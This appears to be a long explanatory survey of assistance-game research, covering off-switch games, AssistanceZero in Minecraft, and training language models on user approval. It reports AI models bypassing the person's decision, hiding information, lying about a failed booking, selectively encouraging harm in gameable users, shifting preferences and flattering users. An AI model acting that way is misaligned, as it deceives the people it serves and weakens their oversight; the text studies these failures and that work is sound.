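Suppose someone is comparing two flats. The first scores 4 for price and 1 for location, and the second scores 1 for price and 4 for location. If they have no settled way of trading price against location, their preferences are incomplete, meaning that they neither prefer one flat nor regard the two as equally good. If they have to choose anyway, their choice will depend on how much price matters to them at that moment. With weight w on price and 1 − w on location, the flats score 1 + 3w and 4 − 3w, so they pick the first when w is above ½. Their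 choice can therefore change from day to day if w drifts around ½.

An assistant that assumes a single fixed utility function will treat these reversals as errors. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, to such an assistant, the person looks like someone who makes random mistakes, especially when their considerations conflict. An assistant certain of the person's utilities would therefore never defer to them. The usual data for RLHF has this problem, because raters generally have to pick one of two answers. Benavoli and colleagues would let people reply that they can't compare the options, and have the assistant learn several utility functions instead of one. One option would then beat another only if, for example, it was at least as good on every consideration and better on at least one.

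The diagnosis is convincing, and letting raters say "I can't compare these" seems worthwhile whatever one thinks of the rest. But the argument does not show that an assistant needs incomplete preferences in order to defer. It rules out deference only for an assistant with no uncertainty, and the 6 − 10e calculation shows that an unsure assistant may still defer to a person who appears to make mistakes. The apparent mistakes may also do little harm. With w at ½, both flats score 2.5, so an assistant that averaged the two considerations would be indifferent to which flat the person chose.

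The remedy also gives a weaker guarantee than the original game. With one utility function, deferring to a faultless person is the best move for an unsure assistant, but with several, Benavoli and colleagues prove only that no other move beats it. Suppose the person already has the second flat, and the assistant could move them to the first. In their model, a person who can't rank the two keeps what they have, so deferring leads to scores of 1 and 4, while acting leads to 4 and 1, and neither move beats the other. The assistant needs a further rule, such as deferring whenever it can't rank its own options, and keeping the person in charge would depend largely on that rule.

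Benavoli and colleagues' simulations support the claim about uncertainty more than the one about incompleteness. Over 1,000 runs, each with 30 noisy comparisons, an assistant that kept only its best estimate of the person's utilities never deferred, while assistants that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

For shutdown commands, Benavoli and colleagues propose a stronger rule that ranks obedience above every task, however many there are, and uses the value of the tasks only to break ties. If obedience merely earned a bonus, an assistant with enough tasks to finish could gain more by ignoring the command. The rule no longer relies on the assistant being unsure of anything, but absolute priorities work badly when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues note that a strict rule against killing could stop a car from ever driving, but they think a shutdown command is clear enough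 to avoid most of this trouble.

### When each player knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the person knows U and everything the assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Each player privately observes something about the situation, and then they play as before. Even if the person is perfectly rational and both players want the same thing, the assistant sometimes does best by not deferring.

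In one example, the person wants to delete some files. Their operating system is version 1.0 or version 2.0, with equal probability, and only they know which. The assistant has a piece of code that works on only one of the versions, again with equal probability, and only the assistant can tell which. Running the code earns:

| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Person has 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
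| Person has 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

If the assistant always defers, a person with version 1.0 should stop it, because the code is worth −1 to them on average. A person with version 2.0 should allow it, for an average of 2, so the players average 1 overall. They do better if the assistant runs code for 1.0 immediately and defers only when it has code for 2.0. The players then earn 3, −1, 0 and 5 in the four equally likely cases, an average of 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that this is the best the players can do. The assistant bypasses the person because the person can't tell harmless code from code that would crash their computer.

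The assistant can always defer without loss if it knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't also know, which is why it does so in the original game. If instead the person knows nothing relevant that the assistant doesn't, it never needs to defer. It would be natural to expect that between these extremes, telling the person more would make the assistant defer more. Garber and colleagues show that this can fail. In a variant of the file game there are three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

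| | Code type A | Code type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always defer. The person then allows the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the person can see the whole number, they can also allow it on version 1.1. Always deferring would then earn about 1.17 on average, but running type A immediately and deferring only on type B earns 1.33, so the person gets to decide less often despite knowing more. Conversely, in another example, an assistant that learns more about the bugs in some code defers more often.

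Part of the explanation is that a person can learn something from the assistant's decision to defer. In the first file game, a person who knows the assistant's policy can infer from its deferral that the code is for version 2.0. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the person's best policy in that game is the same whether or not they make the inference. Garber and colleagues show that the surprising effects of extra information persist even when the person draws no inference from the assistant's deferral. Giving such a person more information can even reduce the reward.

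### What communication repairs

In the first file game, if the assistant could say which version the code was for, it could always defer, and the players would average 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can send everything it has observed without penalty, always deferring is optimal.

Letting the assistant send a limited set of messages never lowers the best achievable reward, but it can make the assistant defer much less. In one of Garber and colleagues' examples, the assistant sees one of three things, two of them rare. If it can't communicate, it should always defer, and the average reward is 7.5. If it can send one of two messages, it should act at once when it sees the common thing, and otherwise defer and tell the person which rare thing it saw. This raises the average to 9.75. With a third message, it can report everything it sees, and always deferring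 is again optimal. The same pattern holds however rare the two observations are. If each has a probability of 1%, adding the second message takes the assistant from always deferring to deferring 2% of the time.

Communication doesn't determine who should make the final decision. If the person can tell the assistant everything they know, there is an optimal policy in which the assistant never defers. If both players can communicate freely, they do equally well whichever of them decides.

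Whether this is bad for the person depends on what the reward leaves out. In the first file game, the person's average payoff is higher when the assistant bypasses them. Garber and colleagues point out that a reward function may not capture everything people care about, and someone might well accept a lower average payoff to keep control of their own computer. Garber and colleagues also assume a single round in which asking carries no penalty, and they leave open how often situations like their examples occur in practice.

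### Why a helpful assistant might hide things

The assistant may also affect what the person knows. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies actions that leave the person with less information than an alternative with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. It identifies three reasons why an assistant acting in the person's interests might take such an action.

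The assistant may hide information to pass on something it knows. Suppose a person asks which of ten versions of a software package are available. Some of the available versions won't work with the person's other software, but only the assistant knows which. If it can't tell the person, its best policy is to leave the incompatible versions off the list. The person will then choose a version that works, even if they believe the list shows every available version.

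The assistant may also hide things to find out what the person wants. In another example, the person is choosing between two computers for a job. They care a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about the brand of processor. Both computers are built for ordinary processors, so if the assistant describes them honestly, the person's choice reveals only which brand they prefer. If the assistant makes one look like a graphics machine, the choice reveals the preference that matters more, which the assistant can use when it later has to choose for them.

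The remaining reason is that the person makes mistakes. Suppose they must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual page gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting. With β = 1, a noisily rational person who reads the manual gets 3.86 on average. If they read the summary, they treat the better setting as worth 4, its average value, and get 3.93 on average.

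Whether each reason disappears depends on how well the person plays and whether the players can talk:

| Reason to hide something | If the person plays optimally | If communication is free |
|---|---|---|
| To pass on what the assistant knows | Can remain | Disappears |
| To learn what the person wants | Disappears | Disappears |
| To prevent mistakes | Disappears | Can remain |

Under optimal play, the trick with the computers is unnecessary because the players could agree on a code in which choosing the first machine means "I prefer graphics processors". Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, since the person would have to ignore which machine they wanted. The person could more easily tell the assistant their preference, which requires a channel from the person to the assistant. A channel from the assistant to the person doesn't help. Communication also doesn't help with the command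 settings, where neither player has private information to share.

Emmons and colleagues also point out that hiding an item can be informative. A person who knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions learns from the shortened list which ones will work. If one judges the assistant's whole policy instead of each action separately, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because someone who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities. That defence is much weaker for the disguised computer, because someone who didn't know the policy would believe something false.

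The example with the command settings also depends heavily on the noisily rational formula. The person does worse with the manual because the formula makes them careless when they learn that little is at stake. The calculation doesn't include the manual's length. If the better setting were worth 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1 or 7, the person would do slightly better with the manual than with the summary, at 0.77 against 0.73. The example shows that hiding information can help someone who makes mistakes, but it is poor evidence about when doing so would help a real reader.

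To see how these reasons trade off, Emmons and colleagues simulated a person choosing among five products. Each player could see a different part of a product's value, and the assistant could hide products. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which in effect made the choice for them. When the person chose more reliably, hiding products also wasted what the person knew about them, so the assistant did better by hiding fewer. If the assistant had no private information and the person chose reasonably well, hiding products only did harm. In these games the assistant hides things to raise the person's actual reward, whereas training on ratings can favour assistants that hide errors to win approval.

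### Advice the person may not follow

An adviser can't act, so the person always makes the final decision. They can ignore bad advice, but even good advice can leave them worse off if they follow it for a while and then stop. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if the person follows it through and 0 if they drop it halfway, and they follow it through half the time. Recommending it is then worth 5 on average. If their own plan would have been worth 6, they would have been better off without the advice.

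Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, model assistance as a series of suggestions. The person accepts each suggestion with probability α and otherwise does what they would have done without it. In their example, going left earns 0.5 and ends the task, while going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. An inexperienced person goes left at the start, but would choose at random if they reached the second choice.

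The best route is to go right twice. If the assistant recommends it, the person goes left anyway with probability 1 − α and earns 0.5. With probability α they go right, and they then earn 1 if they accept the next suggestion too, or 0 on average if they don't. The expected reward is

(1 − α)/2 + α²

This is below 0.5 whenever α is between 0 and ½. It is lowest at α = ¼, where the person earns about 0.44, less than they would have earned by ignoring every suggestion.

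The remedy is to plan for what the person will actually do. Dieckow and Murena replace the task's transition rule with one in which the suggested action happens with probability α and the person's usual behaviour happens otherwise. The assistant's suggestions come from the best policy for this modified task. They prove that if the assistant knows α and the person's usual behaviour, its advice never leaves the person worse off on average than no advice. In the example, the assistant should suggest going left when α is below ½ and right when α is above ½. This is a best response to a person whose behaviour is fixed, as in the POMDP described earlier, except that the assistant can influence the world only through its suggestions.

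An assistant working with a new person has to learn how they behave. Dieckow and Murena's assistant starts with a belief about the person's acceptance rate and habits, and updates it each time the person accepts or rejects a suggestion. They tested the method on simulated people who moved around a grid and were drawn to some landmarks and avoided others. When the person accepted at most 30% of suggestions, this assistant did much better than one that always recommended the best route. The most harmful error was assuming people would accept advice far more often than they did. In a version where acceptance fell over time and the assistant could stay silent, it saved its suggestions for the moments that mattered most.

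No real people took part. In the model, the person's habits are fixed, so they never learn from a suggestion. Unlike a human adviser, the assistant can't improve its chances by explaining the whole plan before they start. An assistant that keeps suggesting left because the person rarely takes advice is giving up too early if they would go right twice once they understood why.

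## Building houses in Minecraft with an assistant that does not know the plan

The games described so far have few possible goals, and several are small enough to solve by hand. In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant for a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and tested it with real people. By their count, earlier work had used fewer than 20 possible goals. The person builds a house in Minecraft from a plan, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan.

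### The building game

The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. At each step, both players can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. They have unlimited blocks and each can see what the other does, but they can't talk. The plans are houses that participants in another study had built freely. Laidlaw and colleagues set some of these aside for testing, so the assistant was tested only on houses it hadn't seen before.

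Let d(s, θ) be the smallest number of blocks the players would have to place or break to turn the current state s into the planned house θ. The reward for a step is the progress the players make:

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

Here s′ is the state after both have acted. A correct move earns +1 and a wrong one −1, whoever makes it. (The paper prints the two distances in the opposite order, but its text gives +1 for a correct move.)

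Some kinds of help require little knowledge of the plan. Once the person has outlined the foundation, the assistant can dig it out without knowing anything about the roof. Adding the final decorations requires much more specific information.

### Why ordinary reinforcement learning did almost nothing

If the person's policy is fixed, finding the best assistant means solving the POMDP described earlier. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that makes a network more likely to repeat actions that led to higher rewards. An assistant trained with PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the plan, but contributed nothing when it couldn't.

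As with fetching a drink, placing a block loses reward on average if it is more likely to be wrong than right, while doing nothing earns 0. An untrained assistant places blocks more or less at random, so nearly all of them are wrong, and it first learns to stop placing them. After that, it gets few examples of correct blocks to learn from.

The shared reward is a noisy measure of the assistant's actions, because it also depends on what the person does. If the assistant places a correct block just before the person makes three mistakes, the total reward falls, and the correct block looks like a bad move. Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because it had to learn both what the person was building and how to help from this one noisy signal.

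### Predicting and planning separately

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates the two. It extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by combining a neural network with a tree search that tries out sequences of moves in simulation. AlphaZero has to know where each move leads and what it earns. In the building game, the next state depends on what the person does, and the reward depends on the hidden plan, so AssistanceZero learns to predict both. A single network takes in the history of the game and produces four outputs:

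| Output | What it predicts | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The block type in each cell of the finished house | The actual plan |
| Person's action | What the person will do next | What the person did |
| Value | The total reward still to come | The reward that followed |
| Assistant's action | Which moves are worth considering | The moves the search chose |

The training program can use the actual plan to correct the network's predictions, but the assistant never sees it while playing.

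The goal output gives ten probabilities for each of 1,100 cells, or 11,000 numbers in total, because listing a probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses would be impossible. The reward counts blocks one at a time, so these probabilities are enough to estimate the reward for placing the next block. If the network gives a cell a probability of 0.8 for stone and 0.2 for air, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

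To choose an action, the assistant runs a series of simulations from the current position. Each one goes through these steps:

1. Choose the assistant action with the highest score, Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n). Q is the action's average result so far, P is the probability the network gives it, n is how often the search has tried it, and N is the number of tries for all actions together. The constant c sets how much the search explores.
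2. Draw an action for the person from the network's predictions.
3. Work out the new state, and estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted plans.
4. Continue from there until the search reaches a position it has not seen before, and use the network's value for everything after that.
5. Update Q for every assistant action along the way.

The assistant then favours the actions that the search tried most often. It runs 100 simulations per move in training and 20 in the tests, about as many as an older graphics card can run in real time.

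The network revises its prediction of the house after each simulated action by the person, so the search can account for what the assistant will learn by watching. In principle, the search can find that the assistant should work on the foundation now and leave the roof until the person has shown its shape. This is another example of the value of information, although here the assistant cannot ask questions.

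Laidlaw and colleagues trained the network on about eight million steps of simulated play. It tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so they penalised it for departing from its earlier predictions. The assistant built 25% of the house with this penalty and 18% without it. It built nothing when it had no memory of earlier moves.

With the same simulated person, the two methods compare as follows. The person's actions include only placing and breaking blocks.

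| | House completed | Person's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off its search during testing and used only the network to choose actions. Its advantage therefore comes from its training, not from extra computation during play.

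### Paying the assistant for its own blocks

To reduce the noise, the best version of PPO rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which raised its share of the house from 2.2% to 3.5%. An extra training signal for choosing the right block type raised this to 7.2%. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant with this reward is no longer solving the assistance game and could be dangerous, because it might get more reward if it stopped the person from acting and did the work itself.

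Suppose ten blocks remain and each player would normally place five. The shared reward is 10 however they divide the work. An assistant rewarded only for its own blocks gets 5, but it could get 8 by delaying the person long enough to place three of their blocks as well. It might only need to stand in the way, since two players can't occupy the same cell. With the shared reward, delaying the person gains nothing and lowers the discounted reward if the house takes longer to finish.

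The new reward also lets the assistant gain from the person's mistakes. If the person places a wrong block and the assistant removes it, the shared reward is −1 + 1 = 0. An assistant rewarded for its own moves gets +1, so it has no incentive to prevent the mistake. This is much like the vacuum robot that gets more reward when there is more dirt to clean up.

Laidlaw and colleagues do not report that any assistant obstructed people. The simulated person ended up with only 62% of the house finished when working with one PPO assistant with the own-blocks reward, compared with 71% when working alone. But the assistant's own contribution was −14%, so it was failing even by the reward it was trained on, which looks more like incompetence than obstruction.

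The AssistanceZero assistant was trained on the shared reward, but one of the study's main measures is still the percentage of the house that the assistant built. This measure has the same weakness as the own-blocks reward, since it can rise either because the assistant helps more or because the person gets to do less. It is more informative alongside the amount of the house completed. A company that judged a coding assistant by the proportion of code it wrote would have the same problem.

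### Choosing a model of the person

Training the assistant takes eight million steps of Minecraft, more than anyone would play with an untrained assistant, so a simulated person plays instead. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight simulated people and compared them with recordings of five real people playing 18 games, nine alone and nine with an experienced player as the assistant.

Two of the models were reward-based and learned to build houses by reinforcement learning, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Three learned to imitate the recordings. The other three used piKL, which runs a tree search for high-reward actions but starts from an imitation model's predictions, so that it favours actions a person might take. The table compares the two reward-based models with the best imitation and piKL models. Prediction error is the cross-entropy on the games people played alone, and lower is better.

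| Model | Prediction error | House built after 5 minutes | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

An error of 1.89 means that the model typically gave the person's actual move a probability of about 15%. For AlphaZero the figure is about 0.1%. The reward-based models build far too fast and in ways that people don't. The imitation model predicts single moves best but builds too slowly, probably because small errors accumulate and lead it into situations that the recordings don't cover. The piKL model is slightly less accurate on single moves but builds at close to the human rate. Laidlaw and colleagues had to tune it to match that rate. It finished 60% of the house in five minutes with more weight on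 reward, and 36% with less weight.

They then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with the piKL models generally did best, and those trained with the reward-based models did worst. The PPO model approximates the noisily rational person from the basic game, so these results are evidence against using that formula alone to train an assistant for real people.

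The piKL model also plans as if the assistant will do nothing. Its imitation part was trained partly on people who had help, so it may have learned some of their signals, but its search never chooses a move to teach the assistant. In the terms of the block game, the assistant is trained mainly for someone who acts as if alone. Milli and Dragan's results suggest that this is the safer assumption.

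### How much the assistant helped

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. The first learned to predict a builder's moves from 10,000 simulated games with the plan removed, and acted when it was confident about what the person would do next, much like a program that autocompletes code. The second started from the first and learned to copy the experienced player who had acted as assistant in the recordings. This is supervised fine-tuning, the stage that comes before human ratings in RLHF. With the piKL person, the results were:

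| | House completed | Person's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete assistant | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero reduced the person's actions by about 27%, close to the share of the house it built. The difference in how much of the house got finished is within the margin of error.

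The fine-tuned assistant had only nine games of expert help to copy, although Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of settings for it. More recordings might have narrowed its gap with AssistanceZero. They did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF. Raters in RLHF usually compare two replies, and the equivalent here would be comparing two single moves. More than half of an assistant's actions are just movement, and it is hard to say whether a step left is more helpful than a step up. This is a reasonable excuse, but raters could have compared longer stretches of play. The experiment shows that the assistance game beat imitation in this setting, but not whether it would beat RLHF.

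The human study used a within-subject design, in which each of the 16 participants tried every condition. Each participant built one house five times. After a practice round alone, they built it under four conditions, in an order that varied between participants: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant. None of the assistants could see the plan, and participants were not told which assistant they had.

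On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would remove the rest. Someone building alone would also break blocks that don't belong, so the person doesn't have to be teaching for the assistant to learn from this.

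The study did not measure whether people built better or worse alone after working with an assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues balanced the order of the conditions so that practice would not distort the comparison, which meant that most participants built alone after at least one round with an assistant. But the study used the solo round only as a baseline. Even a separate analysis would provide little evidence about dependence, because every participant had an assistant at some point, the help lasted for a few short rounds, and participants had a blueprint to follow, which left them without much skill to lose. The training could not have detected a loss of skill either, because the simulated person was the same for every house.

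### From houses to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using the same approach to train language models. The players' actions would be chat messages, and the state would be the conversation so far. The hidden goal would be a written description of a task, given to a language model that plays the person. Another model, also given the description, would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant that fooled the simulated person would still get a low reward if the judge detected the deception. For coding, the goal could be a set of tests that the person can't see, so the assistant would benefit from fixing bugs the person had missed.

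*CollabLLM* (2025) trained language models using each reply's estimated effect on the rest of a simulated conversation, instead of the quality of the reply alone. In a study with 201 people, this increased their satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the proposal. The simulated person and the judges know what the person wants from the conversation, and the assistant has to work it out. Suh and colleagues changed only the simulated person, which was either a language model told to play a user or the same model fine-tuned on what real people had written to chatbots.

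They then had 283 people do writing tasks, choosing at each turn between replies from two assistants. The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 51% of comparisons against the original, untrained assistant, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned model won 58% against the original and 57% against the one trained with the role-playing model. In simulation, the two trained assistants scored almost the same when talking to the role-playing model, at 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100. With the fine-tuned model, they scored 72.9 and 82.5, so a developer who tested the first assistant only with the role-playing model would have missed the problem.

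This agrees with the Minecraft results. A simulated person can be capable without being realistic. Using a larger fine-tuned model produced a significantly better assistant, but using a larger model for the role-play did not.

Suh and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning, without separate goal prediction or tree search, and training did not collapse as it had with PPO in Minecraft. A likely reason is that a language model can already predict fairly well what people tend to ask for, while the Minecraft assistant was trained from scratch. In *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), the assistant learns from a teacher that has access to the simulated person's mental state, which is closer to how AssistanceZero used the hidden plan in training.

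All of this assumes that someone can write down the goal before the conversation starts. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. In its version of the game, the person has a set of goals that can change during the conversation. Someone might ask for cake ingredients, then decide on a vanilla cake for 12, and later remember that it has to be dairy-free. The assistant uses a language model to propose possible sets of goals, discard unlikely ones and rank the rest, without further training.

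In simulated shopping, household and coding tasks, at least one version of this assistant matched or beat assistants that worked only from the conversation or a summary of it, though it cost somewhat more to run. When the right answer was among the candidates, comparing them in pairs found it every time in a 30-question test, while asking the model directly succeeded 56–63% of the time. When the model had to come up with the candidates itself, accuracy fell to 33%, no better than without tracking goals. Thinking of the right goal seems to be harder than recognising it. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by training the assistant to increase what the person is able to do, without inferring a goal.

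## Rewarding the assistant for the person's approval

Every assistant discussed so far has shared the person's reward, except the Minecraft assistants that were rewarded for their own blocks. A company that runs a chatbot can't observe the person's reward, but it can observe whether people press thumbs up and whether they come back. If it trains the assistant on either of these, the assistant and the person have different rewards, even if the company calls the assistant helpful.

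Suppose someone asks an assistant to book a flight and the booking fails. If the assistant admits this, the person presses thumbs down and books another way, which is worth 0.8 to them after the inconvenience. If it tells them the flight is booked, they press thumbs up, then lose 1 when they reach the airport without a ticket. The assistant gets +1 for thumbs up and −1 for thumbs down, so its best response is to lie.

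Much of the earlier theory no longer holds when the assistant is rewarded for the person's approval. In the off-switch game, for example, such an assistant gains nothing by letting the person stop a bad act that the person would have approved of at the time.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs up and thumbs down. Other language models played all the users and gave the feedback. The main model trained was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to avoid harmful replies. In each round it had conversations of one or two turns with the simulated users, and training then made replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the disapproved ones less likely.

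| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking | Not hearing about an error they couldn't see | To claim success, or talk them out of booking |
| Advice | A good experience after a harmful act, such as trying smoking | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

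The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

At first, every simulated user was gameable, meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the therapy users gameable, and gave those users backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the backgrounds didn't mention gullibility.

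Being rare doesn't protect gameable users. Suppose 2% of users approve only of harmful replies and 98% only of sound ones. A model that always replies soundly gets 98% approval, and one that always replies harmfully gets 2%. A model that can tell the two groups apart gets 100%. It can exploit the minority without losing any approval from the majority, and an average over all users hardly changes. The models trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

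Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. One was to mix in ordinary safety training, which did little to reduce the harmful behaviour even when it made up 75% of the data. It did improve the models' test scores, so it could make a harmful model look safe.

The other safeguard used a separate language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to question whether the user should travel. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

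Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either. When Williams and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning before replying, that reasoning nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user.

The study shows what behavior this kind of training can produce if gameable users exist, but not how common those users are. Williams and colleagues admit that the feedback in the advice setting was unrealistic. The study also didn't test whether the model made anyone dependent, since the users described as dependent were already dependent at the start.

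### When the assistant can change what the person likes

Assistance games usually assume that the person's goal θ stays fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the assistant change it. In their model, the transition rule gives the next θ as well as the next state:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Here a is the assistant's action, and θ covers anything that affects how the person judges what happens, including beliefs and moods.

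Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences the person if it changes how θ is likely to develop, compared with what would happen if the assistant did nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that is best under that objective influences the person.

Suppose an assistant chooses something for a person to read or watch on each of two evenings. The person prefers essays at first, but if the assistant shows them short clips, they prefer clips from then on. They rate each evening according to their preference at the time, and an evening with nothing to read or watch gets 0.

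| | Essay | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| Taste for essays | 5 | 3 |
| Taste for clips | 1 | 10 |

Showing an essay on both evenings earns the assistant a total rating of 5 + 5 = 10. Showing clips on both evenings earns 3 + 10 = 13, and no other sequence earns more. The assistant gives up 2 points on the first evening to gain 5 on the second, so maximising the ratings gives it an incentive to influence the person. If there were only one evening, it would show the essay.

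These numbers alone don't determine whether the change is bad for the person. If the essays were pop songs and the clips were jazz, the same table could describe someone learning to love jazz. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, so it is hard to see how a formula based only on the ratings could distinguish manipulation from education.

They compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each. The middle column below applies them to the two evenings.

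| What the assistant maximises | Its choice | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by the taste of the moment | Clips | Rewards changing the person |
| Ratings by the final taste | Clips | Ignores what the person wanted before |
| Ratings by the initial taste | Essays | Can lock people into what they first wanted |
| Only the next rating | Essays | Can favour clickbait, which pays now and costs trust later |
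| Ratings by the tastes the person would have had without the assistant | Essays | Gives up on improving on those tastes |
| Ratings of the moment, with no influence allowed | Essays | May leave almost nothing the assistant can do |
| Ratings by one taste the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Someone has to decide which taste is right |
| An outcome that every taste prefers to no assistant | Not settled | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

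Under the last objective, all four sequences of essays and clips are better than doing nothing when judged by either taste, but none is better than another when judged by both, so the objective gives no basis for choosing between them. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, where an assistant can turn someone into a conspiracy theorist, the same objective allows only inaction.

Carroll and colleagues liken recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to the first objective, and standard RLHF to the second, because raters judge a reply after reading it. Changing how far ahead the assistant plans doesn't solve the problem. They prove that an assistant that maximises the ratings a person gives at each moment will, if it plans far enough ahead, cause a one-time, irreversible shift in the person's taste when the new taste leads to higher ratings in the long run. With clickbait, planning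 further ahead helps, because only an assistant that looks ahead can take the loss of trust into account.

They don't think this makes good assistance impossible, since people help friends whose preferences change without having a theory of how to do so. That is reasonable, but an AI assistant, unlike a friend, may be trained on millions of ratings.

### Flattery and the wish to return

Outside simulations, the best-studied way to win approval is sycophancy, or excessive agreement or flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than other people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an assistant that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done.

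People who talked to the flattering assistant were more convinced that they had been right, and their willingness to repair the relationship was about 10% lower. They also rated its replies 9% higher, trusted it 8–9% more, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. Training an assistant on any of these ratings would reward flattery.

Some of the difference may come from people disliking the assistant that told them they were wrong. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral assistant because people often took neutral replies as approval.

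In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a second language model to remove validating language. They assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, with which they had 12 conversations over three weeks, or to no assistant. People with the flattering assistant had a smaller gap between their inclination to ask friends and family for advice and their inclination to ask the assistant, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, than people with the neutral one. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people.

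In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and picked one to continue with. The flattering assistant was the choice of 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

These results are good evidence that flattery earns approval, but weaker evidence that it causes dependence, despite the title of Cheng and colleagues' paper. After a single session, their participants said they would return, but nobody measured whether they did. Ibrahim and colleagues set the number of conversations, so they couldn't tell whether flattery made people use the assistant more. Neither group tested whether using the assistant made people worse at handling a new dilemma without it.

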